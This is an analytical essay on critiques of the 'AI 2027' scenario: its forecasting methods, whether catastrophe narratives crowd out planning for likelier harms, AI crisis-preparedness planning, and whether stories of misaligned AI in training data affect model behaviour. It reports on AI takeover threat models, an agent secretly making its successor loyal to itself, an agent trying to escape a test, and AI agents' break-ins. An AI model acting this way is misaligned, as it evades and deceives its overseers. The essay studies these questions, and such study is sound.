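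Some critics think the authors should have chosen another year. One argued that medians of 2028 and 2031 made 2029 or 2030 the obvious choice, and that people would dismiss the whole warning once 2027 had passed without superintelligence. Lifland replied that using the most likely year is fine if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. The invented forecast from earlier, which gave a 19% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027, would pass this test, even though a 2027 title would very probably be too early.

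Lifland later conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's. He recalls giving some weight to the argument that people needed to hear that things could get crazy very soon, but says that how well the title would spread wasn't an explicit consideration. Another critic suggested that even "AI 2027–2047" would have understated the uncertainty, since for both lead forecasters the 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence are more than a century apart. (It would also have been a much worse title.)

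The two endings were partly meant to prevent this kind of misreading. Lifland says the team worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. If the research on unpacking applies, describing a future in which humans survive should lower readers' estimates of the probability of extinction. But both endings contain a fast takeoff, so the scenario doesn't make a decade of slow AI progress as easy to picture. The team had hoped other people would write alternatives, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

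### Does the research make the story too convincing?

A physicist who blogs as titotal had a different complaint about how *AI 2027* was presented. The scenario came with five research supplements, graphs and computer code. He thinks the compelling story and apparently rigorous research together may explain why it spread so widely and was treated as a serious forecast. He examined its model of when AI would match the best human programmers and decided that the model didn't deserve this trust.

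Part of the model concerns the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, and so on. All the doublings together can't take more than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity in less than four years, whatever task length it starts from.

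One person tested this by changing the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's median moved to 2035, but its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. titotal accepts that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation over a short period. He objects that the choice of curve has an enormous effect on the dates and that the authors gave little reason for choosing it. He drew six curves that he thought the same data could support, and they put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

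He also found that the write-up described fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation never used that curve. Lifland told him that the curve had informed the forecasters' estimates. A casual reader would have assumed that the simulation used it directly, and few would check the code. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that people trust a risk estimate more because it contains a number. Presenting thousands of simulated futures could have the same effect.

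Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several misleading parts of the write-up, which they blamed on a lack of polish. They still called superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland's median date for AGI then moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, according to the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts. On AXRP, he said titotal had made some good points but was too dismissive of this sort of work generally.

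A two-year change is small compared with the uncertainty *AI 2027* had already acknowledged, so the criticism weakened the model's apparent precision more than the claim that AGI might come soon. But the apparent precision is what matters for readers' estimates. titotal says he has seen people base life decisions on the model. This is the most direct claim that *AI 2027* misled its readers, although he doesn't say how many people did this or what they would have done otherwise.

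### When is a change of mind a distortion?

Lifland told AXRP that many readers had "made updates in the right direction", because they now realised that AGI could come quickly. If their original estimates were too low, a story that raised those estimates might have made them more accurate. To show that *AI 2027* misled readers, critics therefore need some idea of what the right estimate was, as well as evidence that the story changed people's minds.

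One common way to score a forecast is by its squared error. If an event has a true probability p and someone gives it a probability q, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on her forecast, so she does better the closer q is to p. If a scenario raises her estimate, the change is an improvement only if the true probability is above the midpoint of her old and new estimates. Suppose that a reader changes her mind on two questions:

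| Event | Before reading | After reading | An improvement if the true chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| An AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |

The reader's new estimate for the AI researcher is better by the standards of the forecasters who follow AI most closely. Lifland's team moved its dates earlier during 2026, and in November it forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down a lot. Mowshowitz puts the chance at somewhat under 50%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a catastrophe only a 2% chance by 2050, so her new estimate for catastrophe is worse by their standards, though Hubinger would think it was better. A single scenario can therefore correct a reader's beliefs about how fast AI might advance while distorting her beliefs about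 how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

People already overestimate some dangers. In one survey, respondents overestimated the proportion of infected people who died of COVID-19. Those who overestimated the share of Americans with red hair were also more pessimistic about the disease. Some people apparently give high answers to any question about something rare, and a frightening scenario might make their errors worse.

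Institutions can make the opposite mistake and underestimate unlikely threats. Montgomery and Nelson note that before September 11, 2001, American agencies failed to act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons because they thought such a plot was highly unlikely. When officials treat a small probability as zero, a vivid story may be the only thing that makes them consider it.

Even when a story moves a reader's estimate in the right direction, the change may owe more to luck than to evidence. Carroll's students favoured whichever candidate they had been asked to imagine winning, so a story about Ford would have swayed them just as well. If a reader of *AI 2027* would have moved just as far the other way after a vivid account of AI research stopping, the storytelling probably changed her mind. If the argument that AI could speed up AI research persuaded her, she can check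 that argument against new evidence, as METR's assessors later did at Anthropic.

Researchers could separate the effect of vividness from the effect of the arguments by randomly assigning people to read a plain summary of the arguments for a fast takeoff, *AI 2027*, or an equally detailed story about a decade of slow AI progress. Everyone would estimate the chances of the same complete set of outcomes before and after reading. If each story mainly raised estimates for the outcome it described, vividness would be a likely cause. If the plain summary changed people's estimates as much as *AI 2027* did, the arguments would explain the change.

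### Helping readers judge the odds

Small changes to a question can prevent many of these mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 117 students how many men out of 100 had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. Only 25% made the conjunction error, compared with 65% of those who gave percentages. Asking for the percentage of men over 55 before the combined percentage reduced the error rate to 31%. *Support Theory* likewise reports that unpacking has a weaker effect when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities.

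Scenario writers could do something similar by asking readers to imagine 100 futures that start from the present. In how many does AI take over AI research by 2030? In how many of those does it become superintelligent within two years, and in how many of those does it kill most people? A reader who answers 40, 20 and 4 can see that she gives the whole sequence a 4% chance, however real the ending felt. She would also have to say what happens in the other 96 futures, which makes it harder to give probabilities that add up to 158%.

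A method tested on short questions about heart attacks might not work on a seventy-page story about the end of the world, but trying it would take little effort. *AI 2027* already had a side panel of numerical forecasts that readers could consult as they read, and three more questions would have fitted there easily.

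## Does attention to catastrophe crowd out planning for likelier futures?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", partly because they thought attention to a speculative catastrophe crowds out work on the harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their statement and disputes it.

Attention to catastrophe crowds out likelier futures only if those futures get less public concern, research money or government planning time than they otherwise would. Showing that catastrophe gets a lot of attention is therefore not enough. It also matters which of these resources is at issue, because they are limited in different ways. A person can worry about two things at once, but a civil servant can't spend the same hours writing two plans.

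### Public worry

The best evidence is about worry, and it mostly goes against the critics. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

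The catastrophe headlines had the effect one would expect on beliefs about catastrophe. In February and again in June, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If people had only so much worry to go round, their ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, should have fallen. This is what happened to those ratings, compared with the control group:

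| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
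| Impact if they happened | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if headlines had no effect on anyone, three or four of those would pass the usual 5% test by luck.

Only one of the six changes is in the direction the critics predict. In May, people who had read about catastrophe thought that immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce this, but half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June result doesn't quite rule out an effect in Britain. The clearest change is in the opposite direction. In February, the catastrophe headlines made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms too. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people warier of AI in general.

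Participants also considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is evidence against the view that the public has already forgotten about bias and job losses. But five headlines are much less exposure than a seventy-page story, and participants didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm when rating them. Someone can rate both nine out of ten and still spend an evening reading about only one.

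### Worry and attention

Psychologists had been studying the same question for other dangers. Their "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worry about a new threat displaces worry about old ones. Some evidence came from the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change fell and more people doubted that it was real. The COVID-19 pandemic later tested the hypothesis much more severely.

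*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. By the second survey, the country had spent about three months in lockdown, yet three of the four ratings of how seriously people viewed climate change had hardly changed. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

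The topics people discussed changed far more. Evensen and colleagues also looked at about 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from an average of 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found that people in the United States shared 80% fewer links about climate change on Facebook as the virus spread that spring. Sharing briefly recovered in the autumn, during record wildfires.

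In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but didn't worry about it less. Worry about the two tended to rise together. The team's 2020 poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, reported that attention to terrorism had also fallen while worry about it had not.

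*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, however, reports that Twitter users in the US and elsewhere posted less about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, and it treats this as support for the original hypothesis. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found that the relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But tweets show what people are thinking about, which isn't the same as what they would tell a researcher they worry about. Lockdowns presumably also stopped many of the marches and conferences that people would have tweeted about.

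Attention probably matters more to planning than worry does. A minister who still worries about fraud but hasn't discussed it since spring won't have done much about it. So the pandemic research gives critics some support, although on a different point from the one they usually make.

It is less clear that the result carries over to two dangers from the same technology. COVID-19 and climate change are separate subjects, with separate experts and government departments. Someone who has read about neither AI takeover nor AI fraud may start with the first and go on to the second. AI also gets little public attention that could be diverted. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, notes that only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup's polls name AI or the advance of technology as the country's most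 important problem. Many more say they are concerned when a pollster asks them about AI specifically.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the media give extinction more attention than better-grounded dangers. They write that the AI agents' break-ins of summer 2026 drew only a few headlines when they came to light. Coverage was orders of magnitude greater in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the company was gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes it as odd that a 27-year-old junior researcher started such a frenzy by repeating warnings that others had made for years.

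The contrast is striking, but Coxon's resignation can't have crowded out coverage of the break-ins, because most of that coverage appeared before he resigned. Narayanan and Kapoor give simpler reasons why there was so little of it, including that hacks are in the news every day and that this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Some people who first heard about AI safety from Coxon may also have learned about the break-ins as a result.

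### Money and researchers

There is hardly any evidence about funding. Nobody seems to have published figures that divide spending on AI risk between extreme and ordinary futures, let alone shown that one kind of spending displaces the other.

The division of funding alone wouldn't settle the matter anyway. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on AI's harms, with $80 million for ordinary ones and $20 million for catastrophes. Five years later, fear of catastrophe has attracted new donors, and the total is $300 million a year, split evenly. The ordinary harms' share has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the amount has nearly doubled, to $150 million. Whether catastrophe crowded them out depends on what they would have received without that fear. If they would have received $200 million, they lost $50 million because of it, but if they would have stayed at $80 million, they gained $70 million.

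The answer depends on who funds the work. A government research council with a fixed budget for AI safety has to take money from one project to fund another. But a philanthropist who cares mainly about human extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research, in which case their funding for work on AI catastrophe took no money from studies of likelier harms, such as biased hiring software.

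In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' case as a formal argument and examine its premises. One premise, drawn from the *Nature* editorial and other sources, is that talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it. The 2024 AI Index Report found that funding for generative AI had grown to nearly eight times its 2022 level, reaching $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this growth, and think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the talk. They add that extra investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

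Another premise is that talk of catastrophe lets technology executives dominate the policy debate. Executives signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk, which the Center for AI Safety organised in 2023, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists with no company to protect.

These replies show that the critics haven't proved their case, but not that they are wrong. (Uuk, one of the co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI.) Work on extreme risks almost certainly draws some people away from other work. A computer scientist who spends five years studying how an AI system might deceive its developers can't spend those years building tools to detect cloned voices. We don't know how many such researchers would otherwise have chosen the second job.

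### How a list of scenarios becomes a list of purchases

In one documented case, the choice of scenarios distorted a government's preparation for emergencies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how US officials in the 2000s wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to list the capabilities that emergency services should have. Twelve of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. The scenarios stayed the same and kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

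This can happen if planners rank capabilities by how many scenarios they would help in. Imagine one capability that helps in all 12 terrorism scenarios and nowhere else, and another that is indispensable in all three of the remaining scenarios. The first scores 12 out of 15 and the second scores 3. An official who buys from the top of the list until the money runs out may never reach the second, even if the three disasters that need it are much likelier than the 12 attacks. Terrorism gets four-fifths of the weight because it makes up four-fifths of the scenarios, although nobody decided it deserved that much.

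The adviser with eight extreme AI scenarios out of ten would be in almost this position. If she ranked capabilities in the same way, the power to shut down data centres would come near the top and better unemployment insurance near the bottom. This is the most convincing account of how extreme scenarios could crowd out planning for likelier ones, because it applies even if every official judges accurately what is likely.

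According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus, which people could pass on without having symptoms. Britain's preparations hadn't allowed for that, and its response was ineffective.

British officials prepared for influenza because it ranked highest when they multiplied likelihood by impact, but they planned for too specific a form of it. The case therefore doesn't show that extreme scenarios distract governments from likelier dangers. An official review later recommended that Britain prepare for a wider range of scenarios and pay more attention to how risks affect one another. A government that replaced its superintelligence scenarios with a single best guess of slow AI progress over the next decade could also be planning too narrowly.

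### Dangers that never reach the list

British planners can also miss extreme futures altogether. Their National Security Risk Assessment, the exercise behind the public register, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Mengesha and colleagues object that these rules exclude the kind of unfamiliar danger that advanced AI might pose.

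The two-year limit would exclude more than the probability floor. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Spread over about four years, that is roughly 1 in 1,300 a year, or some 75 times the floor, so an official who accepted even this low estimate would have to consider the risk. But the two-year limit would stop officials in 2026 from considering a crisis they expected in 2029. By the time they could consider it, they would have two years or less to pass emergency laws and hire people who understand the systems.

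Britain's register also lists AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure on society, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency. Emergency planners therefore can't be spending much time on sudden AI disasters. Extreme futures do get some official attention, since the country's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous capabilities, but they are far from the government's only concern.

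Even so, some politicians worry about distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* recounts that a House of Lords committee said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not divert policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee also accepted that it couldn't rule out catastrophe, and noted that there might be no early warning.

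### Choosing scenarios for their variety

Mengesha and his co-authors propose a way to plan for AI crises without first agreeing on which ones are likely. They start with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, a small group using AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers. For loss of control, the questions are whether few or many actors have access to the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has improved itself. Covering every combination makes it harder to fill the collection with versions of one story.

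They then list 65 things a government might need to be able to do, such as containing a model that somebody has already deployed. For each scenario, they ask whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could take its place. They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply whichever rule it prefers to these ratings:

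| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it helps at least moderately and its side effects aren't severe |
| Decisive-only | it changes the course of the crisis and its side effects aren't severe |
| Do-no-harm | it helps at least moderately and costs only the government's own money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least moderately and nothing can replace it |
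| Worst-case | it meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top almost every time. If that result holds, a cautious government and a bold one could start by investing in the same capabilities and debate the rest later. The decisive-only rule was the exception, because coordination helps a little in almost every crisis but rarely ends one. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model counted in 32%, more than any other capability.

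The team also looked for capabilities that only the existential scenarios required, and found four: containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. On this evidence, a government that has prepared for ordinary catastrophes could cover the worst cases by adding these four capabilities. Extreme scenarios would then take up a much smaller share of its planning than of the published stories.

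These results all come from a pilot that rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, and they say the ranking is tentative. Rating the other 52 could lengthen the worst-case list or change the order. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, so one or two different choices might have changed what those scenarios seemed to require.

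The worst-case list may be expensive even though it is short. Nobody estimated the cost of the four kinds of containment, and the power to shut off commercial computing on short notice could be very expensive and badly damage political trust. The list is also short only for a government that already has the other capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government that had acquired half of them might have gained almost nothing.

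The RAND researchers believe planning for hard cases helps with milder problems. The pilot also can't show whether planning for catastrophe does, because its collection contains no mild scenarios, such as a decade of falling wages for junior clerks, so none could influence the list. All four kinds of crisis are severe, and where several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the most severe one. They compared their collection with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of them, but most suited the world called "Take-off" better than the one called "Slow Burn".

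The team acknowledges that its mix of scenarios acts as a set of weights, as the terrorism planners' mix did. As a safeguard, it states in advance how it chose the scenarios, which helps outsiders notice what is missing, and revises the collection when circumstances change.

One of their suggestions is that governments decide now which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check which of its staff already know whom to call at the AI companies and in allied governments. In the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials built these networks of contacts after the trouble had started. The suggestion would cost very little to carry out and doesn't depend on the ratings being exactly right.

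### The case for resilience

In their big-tent essay, Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of the focus on extinction, agree with the AI safety and effective altruism communities that societies invest far too little in protection against catastrophes. Their main example is pandemics. In 2019, a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned in a report that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year. Since the 2009 influenza pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out. Even after COVID-19, governments provided only a fraction of the money needed.

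Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that voters reward politicians for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. If so, a pandemic plan's main competitor for funding is usually everyday spending, not a more exciting catastrophe. Ending discussion of superintelligence would then free little money for vaccines.

Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state, because its experts have no tradition of modelling catastrophes. The insurance market Lloyd's won't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, since the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb. Years before the latest AI models, Narayanan was teaching Princeton undergraduates that a chain of failures could take down nearly the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor accept that swarms of AI agents might be able to cause a similar outage, and they want security researchers to study that risk.

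That would be an extreme future. So they disagree with the people who write about AI takeovers more about evidence than about severity. They want governments to prepare for dangers whose causes researchers already understand, such as engineered diseases and fragile networks, and they think AI amplifies those dangers. They also worry about damage that accumulates slowly, such as the decline of journalism, which chatbots speed up by sending far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did. They consider warnings of extinction sincere but mistaken, and believe that what they call "p(doom) culture" works against a broader idea of safety.

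Resilience in this sense means being able to absorb a shock whatever its cause. A hospital with spare beds and a stock of masks can use them in a natural pandemic, after a laboratory accident, or after an attack planned with an AI model, so the official who buys the masks doesn't need to know which is most likely. It is harder to see what would similarly protect the hospital from a superintelligence trying to destroy it. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* therefore rejects the idea that governments can treat some risks as speculative and give them a lower priority. If the evidence for a danger will arrive only when it is too late to respond, governments that wait for better evidence will not prepare in time.

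In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* was hard to find. Two months later, they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo and his colleagues still thought that AI would radically transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expected the kind of gradual economic growth that earlier technologies had brought.

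They could still agree on a fair number of policies. An AI-generated abstract of the article lists independent audits of AI developers, rules requiring developers to disclose more, and governments that can track what AI systems can do. It also opposes letting AI control critical systems on its own or improve itself without monitoring. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, which argues for a broader safety agenda, proposes similar measures, including a confidential database of near misses like the one airlines use. The database could record both a chatbot's dangerous medical advice and an agent's attempt to escape a test.

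An office that did this work could plan for one future without taking staff away from planning for the other. The two priorities begin to conflict over measures such as a law that halts the training of the most advanced models for a year. Such a law might prevent a catastrophe if Kokotajlo is right, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it would delay useful products and use up political goodwill that a government could have used for hospitals and networks.

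## Can publishing a catastrophe scenario change what happens?

Publishing a scenario about AI can change what happens, because some of its readers build AI, fund it or regulate it. Guesses about the next pope, by contrast, have no effect on the cardinals' vote. Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, discusses this contrast with her interviewer in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a Reboot podcast episode about *AI 2027*. A scenario can make its events less likely if readers act to prevent them, or more likely if readers act as though they can't be prevented. It might also affect AI systems directly, since they learn from text on the internet.

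### Warnings that prevent what they describe

In a footnote that *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes, the *AI 2027* team denies trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and says it hopes these events won't happen. The best outcome for Kokotajlo and his co-authors would be for their scenario to look foolish in 2030.

If a published scenario prompts people to take precautions, the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence that the danger wasn't real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 5% if people take precautions. If no catastrophe has happened by then, they should lower their 50% estimate to about 44% if nobody took precautions, but only to about 49% if people did.

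Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked. We can test that claim by asking whether people took precautions in time and whether those precautions could have stopped the catastrophe. We can also check whether the earlier steps in the scenario happened. If AI never took over much of AI research, a takeover of the kind in *AI 2027* was never close, whatever regulators did. The November forecast by Lifland's team is easier to judge than most because it assumes that nobody slows AI down much. If governments halt the largest training runs in early 2027, its dates will go untested. But if nobody slows anything down and no superhuman AI researcher appears, that will count against the forecast.

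### When a forecast becomes a schedule

Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Sarma and colleagues describe how this observation, known as Moore's law, became the industry's plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms, investors and governments coordinated their spending around it. A company that made chip-printing machines could start work on the next generation knowing roughly when its customers would want it. Moore himself called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace.

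Moore's law was benign because the people who made it come true wanted faster chips. Nobody is trying to bring about the race ending of *AI 2027*, but companies do want many of the developments that precede it. *AI 2027* puts a superhuman coder in March 2027, which gives companies and their investors a date to beat. The scenario could speed up the early developments it describes while making people more determined to avoid the ending, leaving them less time to do so. Huang compares this with venture capital, where hype attracts money to a product, which then helps the product win its market.

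Influence also runs from the companies to the writers. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because their writers draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives. In his view, we shouldn't be impressed when such a forecast comes true, since it only means that companies with trillions of dollars did what they had planned. If he is right, publishing the scenario can't have changed those companies' plans much. It might still matter to a minister who hadn't heard of the plans. (Recht also claims that the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, even if it kills us all, but he quotes nobody saying so.)

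### Does a story about a race encourage racing?

Huang's main complaint is that *AI 2027* makes its future seem inevitable. She wanted it to identify what drives AI progress and what readers could do to change the direction of that progress. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found it discouraging. People do decide the story's outcome, when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. But Huang finds it bleak that humanity's fate depends on whether the vote is 6–4 or 4–6, and very few readers will sit on such a committee.

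Her interviewer adds an example from national security. A government that assumes its rival wants to escalate will interpret whatever the rival does as escalation, and its response may provoke the real thing. A simple game shows when a story could have this effect. Two countries each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back, and the table gives the value of each result to one of them:

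| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 7 | 4 |

If q is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 10(1 − q) and racing is worth 7(1 − q) + 4q. Holding back is better when q is below 3/7, or about 43%. If a scenario raises each government's estimate of q from 30% to 50%, both will race, and the scenario will come true even though both would have preferred to hold back.

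But a scenario can also change how much governments value racing. A government that took the race ending of *AI 2027* seriously might value racing at only 3 if its rival holds back and 1 if both race. Holding back would then be better unless q was above 7/8, or about 88%. So the effect of *AI 2027* depends on whether its readers mostly remember that DeepCent is two months behind or that Agent-4's successor beats both sides. And if a government would race whatever its rival did, changing its beliefs about the rival would make no difference.

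Others in the field share Huang's worry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that the belief that doom is inevitable is both false and self-fulfilling. The post *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* quotes his essay and suggests, though only as a possible example, that Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* may have contributed to a race.

Kokotajlo replied to Huang on Twitter. As she recounts it, he said that his team didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said they planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, because these would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a handful of powerful people to pull strings. Huang thinks he underrated his influence and should have waited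 to publish until the recommendations were ready.

She was probably right about his influence. Within weeks of publication, members of the *AI 2027* team had spoken at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, and the vice president later read the scenario. Whether it encouraged racing or caution is much less clear. By October 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were urging a slowdown, which would be surprising if the scenario had mainly encouraged racing. But the AI agents' break-ins that summer could explain the change at least as well as the scenario could.

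### Stories about bad AI as training data

A language model is first trained to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. If much of that text describes AI systems that deceive people and seize power, the model might learn that AIs behave this way and then do so itself. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, raised this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). Kokotajlo agreed with the post but asked for a disclaimer, because he expected people to use it against anyone who discussed misaligned AI. Turner then added that companies should change how they train AI, and that pessimists shouldn't stop sharing their opinions. He doubted that their silence would matter among trillions of tokens (the words and word fragments that models learn from). In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction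 could be a problem*, he calls the effect "pretty hypothetical".

There is now experimental evidence. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens, and only the material about AI differed:

- One learned from ordinary web text.
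- One learned from the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI.
- One learned from ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the total.
- One learned from ordinary text plus a similar amount about AI systems that face the same temptations and behave well.

The team then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, based on Agent-4's plans for its successor, the model is designing its own replacement and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the main set of questions, but not those in another set, which came from textbooks. The next table shows how often each model chose the misaligned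 action:

| Training text | Main questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI can evidently affect how a model answers, but the results only weakly support the worry about catastrophe stories. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil robots, so we can't tell which kind of text was responsible for the 14-point improvement on the main questions. Adding millions of documents about misbehaving AI made the model only 6 points worse on questions resembling those documents, and no worse on the others. The questions had two options, so a model that answered at random would also score about 50%.

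These results are for models straight after pretraining. Companies then give their models further training, called post-training, to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. The good examples still helped after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

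A single scenario is likely to add little to a model's misalignment rate, by a rough calculation. At seventy pages, *AI 2027* is perhaps 50,000 tokens long. The synthetic documents about misbehaving AI came to 5.5 billion tokens, equal to 110,000 copies of it. If the effect is proportional to the amount of text, one copy would raise the misalignment rate by about 0.00005 percentage points. Reposts, summaries and commentary equal to a thousand copies would raise it by 0.05 points. In a training run with trillions of tokens, they would be a smaller share of the text and might have even less effect.

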